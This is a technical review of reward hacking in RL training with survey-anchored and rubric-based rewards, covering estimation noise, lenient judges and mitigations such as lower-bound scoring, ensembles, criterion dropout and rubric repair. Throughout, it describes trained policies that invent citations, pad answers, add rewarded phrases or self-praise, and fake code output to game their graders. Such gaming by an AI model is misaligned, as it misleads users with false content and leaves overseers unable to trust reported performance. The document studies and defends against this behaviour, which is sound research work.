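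A real reward model makes similar errors on similar drafts, which lowers these figures. If the errors on any two drafts have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement for 256 drafts drops to 1.0. Picking the wrong draft does harm only when the drafts differ in true value. If true values also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are independent again, the top-scoring draft of 256 has an average score of 3.2 and an average true value of 2.5, compared with 2.8 for the best draft in the batch.

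The health reward has far fewer errors to search through. Among answers of equal length, only the three yes-or-no attributes affect the score. The error in an answer's score, relative to an answer with none of these attributes, is the sum of the errors in the weights of the attributes it has, so it cannot exceed the sizes of the three weight errors added together. If the survey estimates each weight with a standard error of 0.1 and each is off by that amount, the limit is 0.3, whether the policy tries 256 texts or a million. This limit assumes that value is a weighted sum of the listed attributes and that the extractor reads them correctly, but the errors need not be independent or follow a bell curve. The same argument covers any reward with a short list of weights, including compositional preference models.

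The average overstatement is smaller than the ceiling. If none of the three attributes mattered, all eight combinations would be equally good, and the policy would choose whichever attributes had positive errors. Its score would then be too high by 0.12 on average, assuming the errors are unbiased and normally distributed. The score of an answer with all three attributes has a standard error of 0.17 if the weight errors are independent. If 256 equally good texts each had an independent error of that size, the highest score would be too high by 0.49 on average.

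With the health reward's actual weights, the curse almost disappears. The smallest weight is 0.4, four standard errors above zero, so sampling errors will almost never stop the policy from aiming for all three attributes. The average overstatement is therefore close to zero, although any single survey could easily be off by 0.17 in either direction.

Sampling noise causes harm when an attribute's true weight is close enough to zero that the survey may get its sign wrong. If an attribute truly lowers an answer's value by 0.05 points and the standard error is 0.1, the survey will give it a positive weight 31% of the time, and the policy will then add it to every answer it can. But each addition lowers the answer's value by only 0.05 points. For an attribute the policy can freely add or leave out, the average loss from getting the sign wrong is never more than 0.17 standard errors, or 0.017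 points here.

A standard error of 0.1 requires a large survey. In the survey on women's health chatbots, which had 957 respondents, the confidence interval for complete accuracy implies a standard error of about 0.16. Reducing it to 0.1 with the same design would take about 2,500 respondents. Reaching 0.1 is harder with more attributes. If a survey covers 60 attributes and shows each in only a tenth of the choices, the standard errors rise from 0.1 to about 0.32. In the extreme case where none of the 60 matters, the score of the top combination would then be too high by 7.6 on average.

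### What the structure costs

A few shared weights keep the noise small because every choice in the survey helps to estimate them. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose there are K possible responses to a prompt, and n people judge each of the M = K(K − 1)/2 pairs. One way to estimate how often people prefer one response to another is to use only the judgements of that pair. The other is to assume that each response i has a single reward rᵢ and that people prefer i to j with probability ½ + rᵢ − rⱼ, so every comparison involving a response can help to estimate its reward.

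With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in any of the estimated probabilities is at most

- √( log(2M/δ) / 2n ) when each pair is estimated separately
- √( 2(K − 1) log(2K/δ) / (nK²) ) when the comparisons are pooled.

For 20 responses, 100 judgements of each pair and 95% confidence, the two error limits are 0.21 and 0.08. The ratio of the first to the second grows roughly in proportion to √K. Both limits are upper bounds, so the gap between the actual errors may be smaller. A survey-anchored reward pools judgements even more widely, across all texts.

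The gain from pooling depends on the assumption that a single reward per response describes people's preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. Pooling gives all three responses the same reward and so predicts an even split for every pair. That prediction is wrong by 20 percentage points, and more judgements would not improve it, whereas separate estimates for each pair would converge on 70%. Pooling lowers the variance of the estimates but adds misspecification error wherever the assumption is wrong.

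Adding up a separate weight for each attribute can rank options wrongly when attributes interact. Jerzak, Chandra and Hazra (2026), in *MiniMax Learning of Interpretable Factored Stochastic Policies from Conjoint Data*, give an invented example about political candidates. Being an outsider adds 5 points of support and being a moderate adds 3, but the combination loses 6 because voters doubt the credibility of moderate outsiders. A plain sum favours the moderate outsider over the hardline outsider, even though the moderate gains only 2 points overall and the hardliner gains 5. Developers could avoid this mistake by adding a term for each pair of attributes, but they would then have to estimate many more weights from the same respondents.

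It is hard to tell from the survey itself whether the structure is good enough. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied the common practice of fitting a model to data, using it to find the best decisions, and then using the same kind of model to predict how much those decisions will help. Of 55 papers they identified in *Management Science*, 53 did this. Most of the 53 used simple models such as linear or logit regressions, so the practice is not confined to complex machine learning.

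Bastani and colleagues tested the practice on algorithms that assign refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They simulated data in which no assignment could beat a random one, then applied a published method, which yielded estimated employment gains of about 60%. Published estimates for such algorithms, which rely on similar methods, range from 22% to 75%. After hearing the criticism, one of the research teams began developing estimates that don't depend on a model, and its preliminary results look promising.

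Bastani and colleagues constructed cases with large false gains despite the usual safeguards. The model predicted new data accurately, the original data came from random assignment, and they used separate halves of the data to choose the decisions and to evaluate them. One cause is misspecification, because models fitted to the two halves share the same wrong form. The other is regularisation, a standard technique that pulls estimates towards simpler models and so biases them in finite samples.

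A choice experiment can have all these safeguards. It assigns attributes at random, it may predict held-out choices well, and a developer can re-estimate the weights from a second group of respondents. Re-estimating the weights exposes errors due to chance, but it cannot show that the trained policy's answers are as good as their scores. To test that, people have to compare those answers with the starting model's.

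### Product lines designed from surveys

Companies searched over survey-based utilities long before anyone trained a language model. In product-line design, a firm estimates part-worths from a choice experiment, then uses a computer to search for the set of products with the highest predicted revenue. Because the estimates are noisy and the search is thorough, this field has had to deal with the optimiser's curse in practice.

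Bertsimas and Mišić (2016), in *Robust Product Line Design*, measured how much such a search can lose. They used a survey for a maker of laptop bags, in which 330 people each compared 16 pairs of bags. The bags had ten attributes, including price, colour and the presence of a handle, which allowed 3,584 possible products. The task was to choose five of them, when customers could instead buy one of three competing bags.

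Bertsimas and Mišić divided customers into segments, each with its own part-worths, and found a product line with high revenue under the fitted model. To see how fragile it was, they drew 100 new samples of 330 from the original respondents, allowing repeats, and refitted the model to each. They then looked for a robust line, the one with the highest worst-case revenue across the 100 models.

With one segment, the ordinary line had a predicted revenue of $67.97 per customer, which fell by 5.6% under the worst of the 100 models. The robust line's worst-case revenue was only 0.5% higher than the ordinary line's. With eight segments, the ordinary line lost 23% in the worst case, and the robust line's worst-case revenue was 12.7% higher. The eight-segment model estimates eight sets of part-worths from the same 330 people, so each set is noisier and the search can exploit more errors. Similarly,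 a reward with fewer weights leaves fewer errors to exploit.

Choosing the wrong kind of model did more damage. Bertsimas and Mišić compared logit models with 3 and 12 segments to a first-choice model, in which each respondent has individual part-worths and always buys the bag with the highest utility. They designed a line for each model and calculated what it would earn if one of the others were true:

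| Line designed for | Revenue under first-choice model | Revenue under 3-segment model | Revenue under 12-segment model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice model | $72.82 | $55.74 | $56.39 |
| 3-segment model | $40.98 | $65.34 | $61.32 |
| 12-segment model | $48.49 | $62.93 | $65.80 |
| All three (robust) | $63.69 | $63.43 | $63.38 |

In the worst case, the three ordinary lines earn 23% to 37% less revenue than predicted. The robust line earns nearly the same under every model, and its worst-case revenue is 14% to 55% higher than theirs. But if the first-choice model is right, the robust line earns 13% less than the line designed for that model.

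All these revenues are predictions, since nobody sold the bags, and a worst case is little guide to a typical one. Bertsimas and Mišić cite an earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, who added errors to the part-worths, designed the product line from the distorted values and calculated its true revenue. That revenue was 2% to 5% below what the firm would have expected. Sampling noise in a choice experiment of ordinary size may therefore reduce revenue only slightly on average, while a wrong model can reduce it a great deal. A robust product line helps only if the set of models considered includes one close to the truth.

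When there are many attributes, the possible combinations far outnumber the respondents, and the single best one cannot be estimated reliably. Jerzak and colleagues instead look for a set of probabilities, one for each attribute level, and penalise distance from the probabilities that the survey used to generate its options. This resembles the KL penalty in language-model training, except that it keeps the search close to what respondents saw rather than to what the starting model tends to write. Jerzak and colleagues also calculate how uncertainty in the weights carries over to the chosen probabilities and the predicted support.

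### Scoring by a lower bound

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about how much the options differ. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, with variances V and E, the best guess keeps only V/(V + E) of each estimate's distance from the average. In the example of 256 drafts with varying true values, this fraction is 0.8, which lowers the top score from 3.2 to 2.5, the average true value of a top-scoring draft.

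Such a correction changes the winner only if some estimates are noisier than others. With V = 1, an estimate of 2.0 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.0, while an estimate of 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks to 1.2 and becomes the higher of the two. If all estimates are equally noisy, their order stays the same, and the correction only prevents disappointment with the winner's true value. The size of the correction also depends on the analyst's choice of V.

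The more common repair in AI training is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty, so that the policy pursues a lower confidence bound on the score instead of the score itself. For a survey-anchored reward, the formula is

lower bound = b̂·a − κ × √(aᵀΣa).

Here b̂ is the list of estimated part-worths, and a lists the differences between the answer's attributes and those of a comparison answer, since choices reveal only differences in utility. Σ is the table of variances and covariances that choice-modelling software reports with the part-worths, and the square root is the standard error of the score. The developer sets κ, which determines how cautious the reward is. The lower bound is also the lowest score the answer could get if the true part-worths lay anywhere within κ standard errors of the estimates, taken jointly. It therefore applies the idea behind a robust product line to a single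 answer.

An answer with all three yes-or-no attributes of the health reward scores an estimated 2.0 higher than one with none. With κ = 2, the lower bound on this difference is 2.0 − 2 × 0.17, or about 1.65. If the survey also covered friendly greetings, with an estimated weight of 0.15 and a standard error of 0.3, adding a greeting would raise the ordinary reward to 2.15 but reduce the lower bound to 1.46. A policy trained on the lower bound would therefore leave the greeting out. The greeting might be a real improvement, but the survey provides little evidence of that.

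The choice of comparison answer determines which uncertainty a developer needs to penalise. If the starting model already writes in plain language, a developer who compares new answers with that model's usual answers doesn't need to penalise uncertainty about plain language, because that attribute hasn't changed. Comparing them with an answer that has no attributes would penalise that uncertainty and discourage the policy from continuing to write plainly.

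κ also has to be large enough to allow for the search. If the errors follow a bell curve, κ = 2 gives a bound that holds about 98% of the time for one text chosen in advance. To have 95% confidence that the bounds hold for every possible text at once, the developer needs κ = 2.8 for three weights and κ = 8.9 for sixty. A short list therefore needs a smaller κ and also has less noise.

### Ensembles and rewards with built-in uncertainty

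A learned reward model has millions or billions of weights, which makes Σ impractical to calculate. Researchers first turned to ensembles, groups of reward models whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores:

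- the mean of the five
- the lowest of the five
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

The gold reward came from a larger model with 7 billion parameters, and in some runs the team reversed 25% of the training labels to simulate disagreement between human annotators. With best-of-12,500 sampling, using the lowest score or the variance penalty did not lead to overoptimisation. Using the mean did lead to it when the labels were noisy, because one badly inflated score can raise the mean. The final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were noisy, and up to about 30% higher when they were clean.

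In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold reward. Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles in their 2024 paper, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

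Newer methods build uncertainty into a single model. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a network to give each answer a bell curve of possible rewards instead of one number. They measure an answer's uncertainty by how much its curve overlaps with those of other answers, and subtract a multiple of that uncertainty from its reward. On a standard test of reward models, their model chose the better answer 84.2% of the time. Averaging an ensemble of five models gave 84.8%, but took five times as much computation.

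The two approaches differed more in how they handled unfamiliar text. When Sun and colleagues tested reward models on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese, the ensemble's disagreement was about the same as on ordinary chat, while their own model's uncertainty rose. During reinforcement learning, a policy trained on an ordinary reward model began to decline after about 600 steps. The policy trained with the uncertainty penalty improved for longer and reached a higher peak.

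However, the overlap measure treats an answer with an extremely high score as less uncertain than an average one, unless its curve is also much wider. Two curves that each have a standard deviation of 1 have an overlap of 1 when their means are equal, but only 0.14 when their means are 4 points apart. The penalty therefore discourages reward hacking only if the network has learned to widen the curve for suspicious answers.

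The reward model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) is closer in structure to a survey-anchored reward. It computes the reward as a weighted sum of factors, and training favours using only a few of them. The factors in a text and their weights cannot be negative, and both have probability distributions instead of fixed values. Duan and colleagues report less overoptimisation and better results on unfamiliar data than with standard reward models. But the network finds the factors itself, so a developer has to work out afterwards what each one means, whereas a survey starts with named attributes.

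A developer can also build an ensemble from a single survey without recruiting more respondents. They can resample the existing respondents 100 times, as Bertsimas and Mišić did, and fit a new set of part-worths each time. The spread of the resulting scores shows how much the reward depends on who happened to take part.

### Errors that every estimate shares

Disagreement between estimates reveals an error only if some of the estimates don't share it. To test how well disagreement warns of errors, Formenti and colleagues trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts and compared their average verdict with a language model's on 37,614 new pairs of answers. The average verdict was wrong on 24.3% of all pairs, on 40.6% of the tenth with the most disagreement, and still on 8% of the tenth with the least. The models disagreed more on a randomly chosen error than on a randomly chosen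 correct verdict 67% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

A single model with built-in uncertainty has the same limitation. Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the labels in their training data. Their model's uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the model predicted with growing confidence that people preferred the worse answers. The researchers consider this correct behaviour, since the labels were the model's only evidence. A consistent mistake by annotators therefore also makes the model look more certain.

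Resampling a survey's respondents does not reveal response bias. If respondents exaggerate, so that a source's estimated weight is 1.0 when its true weight is 0.5, resampling them yields weights near 1.0 every time. With a standard error of 0.1 and κ = 2, the lower bound is 0.8. With 100 times as many respondents, the standard error drops to 0.01 and the lower bound rises to 0.98, so a larger survey weakens the penalty without reducing the bias.

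Qualities that the survey leaves out carry no penalty either, because an attribute without a weight has no standard error. The two answers about a child's fever therefore get the same lower bound as well as the same score, even though one of them includes the dangerous advice about aspirin.

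## How a policy exploits the step from text to attributes

A better survey cannot reduce measurement error, because the survey sets the part-worths but the extractor determines which of them count toward an answer's score. The 200-word health answer without a source, for example, scored 0.6. If the policy adds a reference to a journal article that does not exist and the extractor counts it as a source, the score rises to 1.6, although the answer's true attributes have not changed. Faking the attributes that people value most raises the score most, even when the survey is accurate.

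An answer can get undeserved credit in three ways:

- The extractor misreads the text. For example, an answer mentions that doctors often treat fevers, and the extractor reports that it names a next step.
- The text shows the signs of an attribute without the substance. It might cite a real article that has nothing to do with the advice, or use short words and bullet points but explain nothing.
- The text states something false, such as the title of an article that nobody wrote.

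A more careful reader would catch the misreading and would often notice empty signs, but could not detect a well-formatted fabrication, because the evidence against it is outside the text.

The wording of an attribute also affects which term of the identity contains the error. Respondents who chose answers that "cite a supporting source" had real support in mind, so giving credit for an irrelevant article is measurement error. If the survey had asked about answers that "contain a citation", a simple program could detect those almost perfectly. Credit for the same irrelevant article would then be correct under the attribute's wording, and the error would be misspecification.

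A fake has an advantage in training if it takes fewer words than the genuine version. Suppose 8% of the starting model's answers cite a genuine supporting source and 2% cite an invented one. The extractor gives both a score of 1.0, but a genuine source takes 100 more words to explain, and the answers are otherwise alike. With a KL penalty of strength 0.25, the best policy cites a genuine source in 50% of its answers and an invented one in 28%. At a strength of 0.1, the figures are 35% and 65%.

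### Rubrics as the closest evidence

Many experiments have trained policies on rubrics, which work much like survey-anchored rewards. A rubric lists weighted criteria for an answer. A judge model marks which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is usually their share of the total weight. The criteria and weights stay fixed during training, so the judge does the same job as the extractor.

The main difference from survey-based rewards is that most rubric weights come from experts or language models. Physicians wrote the rubrics in HealthBench, a widely used set of medical conversations, and language models wrote most of the rubrics used for training. Rubric experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether survey weights are right, but more about measurement error, since a judge can misread a text no matter who chose the weights.

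Rubrics also usually have separate criteria for each prompt, whereas a survey-anchored reward applies the same few attributes to every prompt. This could make the survey-anchored reward easier to exploit. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout* that a trick that satisfies a generic criterion such as "well-organized" raises the reward on every prompt that includes it. But with only four attributes, a developer can test the extractor on thousands of hand-checked examples of them, which is impractical for rubrics with about 26 different criteria per prompt.

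### Judges that give too much credit

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated a judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, they used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) for one run and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) for another. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), whose verdicts were not used in training, then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Any gap between the panel's scores and the training judge's therefore comes from how the training judge read the text.

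Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited. The exploitation rate is the share of that new credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training (medical / science) | 82.9% / 75.8% | 92.1% / 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly credited before training | 10.3% / 19.8% | 4.8% / 5.5% |
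| Exploitation rate, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new medical credit was undeserved. A test before training would have shown only that the judge wrongly credited about one criterion in ten. The two figures have different denominators, but the rise in the exploitation rate shows that the policy got more and more of its reward from the judge's mistakes. The rate rose almost identically for larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. These rates are probably too low, because a credit counted as undeserved only if all three panel members rejected it.

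With the weak judge, the policy's answers also got worse on HealthBench, which the team did not use for training. The score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the strong judge it was still improving at the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some. In 35%, the judge credited the answer with something it had left unsaid. In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a similar topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The proportions are less certain than the counts, because GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, wrote the descriptions that the team sorted.

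The health reward's most valuable attribute, "cites a source that supports the answer", is open to the first kind of mistake because a judge can give credit for a source without checking that it supports the answer. A developer could have the extractor check separately whether there is a source and whether it supports the answer, and give credit only if both are true.

### Correct readings of an incomplete rubric

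A strong judge did not guarantee better answers. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it.

On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because the rubrics rewarded content far more than they punished mistakes. Criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require a fact check or forbid something carried 8.6%. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the inclusion criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share they met in the second group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became longer and contained more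 claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and the team ran each configuration only once.

Under the identity, this loss is misspecification, because the reward omits qualities that readers want. The strength of the judge still matters. Across all the main runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

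Three of the health reward's four attributes also require something to be present. Its length term would have discouraged much of the padding, but nothing in the reward would have stopped the decline in factual correctness.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody knows an answer's true quality for certain. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore added its own biases to the reward. One copy of the model Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against the rubric. A second copy looked for one irrelevant feature and added a bonus of 0.5 to the reward if it found that feature. The score without the bonus was the measure of quality.

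The team tested four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a specific layout. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, with a bonus for each feature separately on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The exceptions were blessings on VerInstruct and the layout on HealthBench. The team suspects that these features were so rare in those runs that the policy would have needed longer training to find them.

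In the six runs with hacking, it began earlier when the exploited feature tended to appear in good answers at the start of training. Training that reinforces good answers also reinforces the features that accompany them. The team measured this association with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if successful answers contain the feature more often than unsuccessful ones. Hacking began earliest, at step 68, with phrases of blessing in health answers, which had an odds ratio of 1.02. It began latest, at step 478, with self-praise in instruction-following, which had a ratio of 0.53.

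Once hacking had begun, how fast it spread depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When simply asked to include each feature, Qwen3-4B did so at least 95% of the time for the words, blessings and self-praise, but only 66% of the time for the layout, which spread most slowly. Changing the size of the bonus hardly affected the speed.

Rewarding self-praise did the most damage in the health runs. Training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise.

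Six runs are few, but they suggest that a policy would learn early to invent citations. Citations probably appear more often in thorough answers, and a language model can easily write one that looks right.

### Spotting exploitation during training

Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent that looks for the start of hacking in training logs. The agent receives prompts, answers, scores and rubrics, but not which bias the team planted. It compares early and late answers, hypothesizes what changed, and narrows down the step where the change began. The best version found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six. The comparison covered only runs that contained hacking, so it did not measure false alarms.

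Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric, then compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. This measure tracked the panel's reward closely in all four main runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judges, both stopped improving midway through training, while the training reward kept rising until the end or nearly the end. A developer could therefore use the measure to decide when to stop training.

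### Rubrics that reward a false answer

A rubric can also reward a false claim directly, even when the grader applies it correctly. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 tasks that demand a conclusion the supplied evidence cannot support. Each task has a certificate that lists the claims the evidence allows. Eleven language models wrote rubrics for the tasks without seeing the certificates.

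One task asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence contains no prevention trials, so the honest answer is that nobody can calculate the probability from it. One model's rubric gave full marks for a probability of 0.0%, on the reasoning that no trials means no chance of prevention. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

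To test the rubrics, Claude Opus 5 read each one and wrote an attacking answer designed to score highly. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored this answer and an honest one against the rubric, and Claude Opus 5 then compared the attacking answer with the certificate. A rubric counted as exploited if the attacking answer violated the certificate and scored at least as high as the honest one. On the main set of 150 tasks, the share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% to 26% across models. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, it ranged from 36% to 98%, while rubrics based on the certificates were never exploited.

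The measured exploitation rates depend heavily on which model checks the answers. Qin and colleagues changed only the checker, keeping the same 45 rubrics, attacking answers and scores. The exploitation rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. A developer who uses another language model to measure an extractor's errors faces the same uncertainty.

The study shows that high-scoring false answers exist and that a capable model can write them on request, but it did not train a policy, so it does not show how often training would produce them. The fault usually lies in the criteria, so reading the answers more accurately would not help. Survey attributes such as plain language do not prescribe an answer to a particular question, which rules out the ivermectin mistake. But the health reward gives no credit for admitting that evidence is missing, so a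 confident false answer with a fake source could still score highest.

### The case for cheap judges

The strongest evidence that judge errors matter little comes from Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics, and also trained the largest model on legal and financial rubrics. They drew the training judges from a pool of twelve models and used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 to score the results.

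With the inexpensive judge Gemma 4 26B, the 8-billion-parameter policy finished on average one point (on a 100-point scale) below its score with the best judge in each test. Grading cost 98.8% less than with the three models that scored the results. An even cheaper judge saved 99.7% and finished 2.7 points below the best, although the gap was 6.2 points on the mixed set of medical tasks.

A judge's agreement with the stronger judges did not reliably predict whether it would train the best policy. For example, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the stronger judges more often than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy trained with GPT-OSS-20B scored 37 on the mixed medical tasks, against 46 with Grok. Training with some judges left the policy worse than before, as happened when the 8-billion-parameter policy used a copy of its own starting model as judge.

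These results conflict less with those of Mahmoud and colleagues than the title suggests, because a cheap judge is not necessarily weak. The twelve candidates included GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong judge, but not GPT-4o-mini. The final scores also came from rubrics, so they could not reveal losses in qualities the rubrics left out.

Moreover, Plesner and colleagues trained for about 100 steps, while in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, the decline with the weak judge began after step 200. The settings differ too much to compare steps directly, but longer training gives a policy more time to find a judge's weaknesses. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that they measured agreement on a fixed set of answers and did not specifically test for exploitable biases. Their results are encouraging for developers choosing a judge on a budget, but do not rule out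 that a policy under heavy optimisation would exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Random errors and learnable ones

Much of the evidence that training tolerates bad judges comes from experiments with random errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic checkers and concludes that the structure of an error matters more than its frequency. Random errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, whereas systematic errors depend on some feature of the text, such as its format, that a policy can learn to produce.

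Suppose an extractor randomly credits a share p of answers that lack a supporting source and misses a share q of those that have one. Adding a real source then raises the average reward by the part-worth times

1 − p − q.

Training still favours real sources, though more weakly, as long as this factor is positive. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, the factor is 0.7.

In a survey-anchored reward, however, even random errors change the trade-offs. The program counts words correctly, so length keeps its full weight, but a source is effectively worth 0.7 instead of 1.0. If a real source takes 400 words to explain, the added length lowers the reward by 0.8. Including the source would then raise the total reward under the survey's weights but lower it under the effective ones. A developer who has measured p and q can correct this by dividing the source's part-worth by 0.7.

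Some policies can tolerate many random errors in their rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and a model's score still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without errors. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%.

Systematic errors can be far more harmful. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can check the answers, with errors deliberately built into the program. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. A rule that rejected correct answers in one common format also mostly delayed it, because the models learned to avoid that format.

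The outcome changed when the checking program accepted wrong answers that had a recognisable feature. In one test, it accepted any answer containing a certain polite word. The model learned to open with that word and still did the sum, but its accuracy stalled at 64.3% because every answer now earned full reward. In another test, the accepted word was the name of a programming language. The model began to write imitation code with made-up output and finished at 0.6% correct, compared with 85.6% when the checking program made no mistakes.

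These outcomes depended on how often the model already produced the feature and how much extra reward the feature brought. The model did not exploit a feature that earned credit only half the time. The number of errors at the start did not predict the outcomes, and training could collapse even when the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers.

Tolerance of random errors therefore does not extend to errors that a policy can learn to exploit. For example, a policy can learn to invent sources. If the extractor accepts them every time, the source term reaches its maximum, and finding real support cannot raise it further. The answer gets worse if an invented source replaces useful advice.

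An extractor should usually withhold credit in unclear cases, because wrongly accepting an answer tends to do more harm than wrongly rejecting one. If the extractor rejects real sources in an unusual format, the policy can switch to another format, whereas accepting fake sources lets the policy stop looking for real ones.

Language-model judges tend to be lenient. In one test that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong mathematics answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, the training judge almost never denied credit that a stronger judge would have given, so nearly all its errors favoured the policy.

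### Stronger judges

The most direct repair is to replace a weak judge with a strong one. In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, this reduced the exploitation rate at the end of medical training from 65% to about 20%. But size alone does not make a judge reliable. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which researchers replaced answers with meaningless symbols or stock opening phrases. On average, a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters accepted about 81% of these replacements, and GPT-4o accepted about 15%.

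A panel of judges helps less than the same number of independent judges would, because its members make some of the same mistakes. In one study in the review, nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent judges. A judge's accuracy can also fall as the policy improves. In another study, a judge without access to the correct answers caught 68% of a weak model's mistakes but only 17% of a stronger model's.

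### Changing the criteria

Yang and colleagues tried to make the reward a less stable target with Rubric Dropout, which randomly leaves out 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step. It scores all drafts for the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

GPT-4o-mini scored the Qwen3 models during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, served as the gold judge. Without criterion dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In the later part of training, dropping about half the criteria raised the average gold score from 28.2% to 30.1%. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, it rose from 50.4% to 57.4%.

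Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. Dropout also did not improve results on the criteria closest to the health reward's source attribute. By the end of the comparison, the gold judge passed fewer than 1% of the ResearchQA criteria that require citations, with or without dropout.

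The method's mathematics partly explains this limit. On average, dropout leaves a draft's advantage over the others unchanged, apart from a scale factor that the training algorithm cancels. But dropout changes the noise in that advantage, which is greatest for a draft that depends on one heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that the noise makes narrow tricks slower to learn, but regard this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

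An invented source would still earn a point whenever the reward included the source term, and no other term would penalise it. A reward with four attributes also has few terms to drop. In steps without the length term, padding would not lower the reward.

They also tested the opposite approach, which gives more weight to criteria that distinguish between a policy's drafts. It did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because it puts more optimization pressure on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit. In a survey-anchored reward, this reweighting would also override what respondents said they valued.

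*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs rubrics before training begins. An attacking model writes an answer that satisfies every criterion but has a serious defect. If an independent judge confirms the defect, another model rewrites the rubric to catch it. The revision is kept only if the attacking answer now loses points and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

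The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. Across three models trained on the rubrics and scored on five measures each, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The number of criteria hardly grew, so most of the gain came from better wording. When the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing an answer, accuracy dropped to 71.7%.

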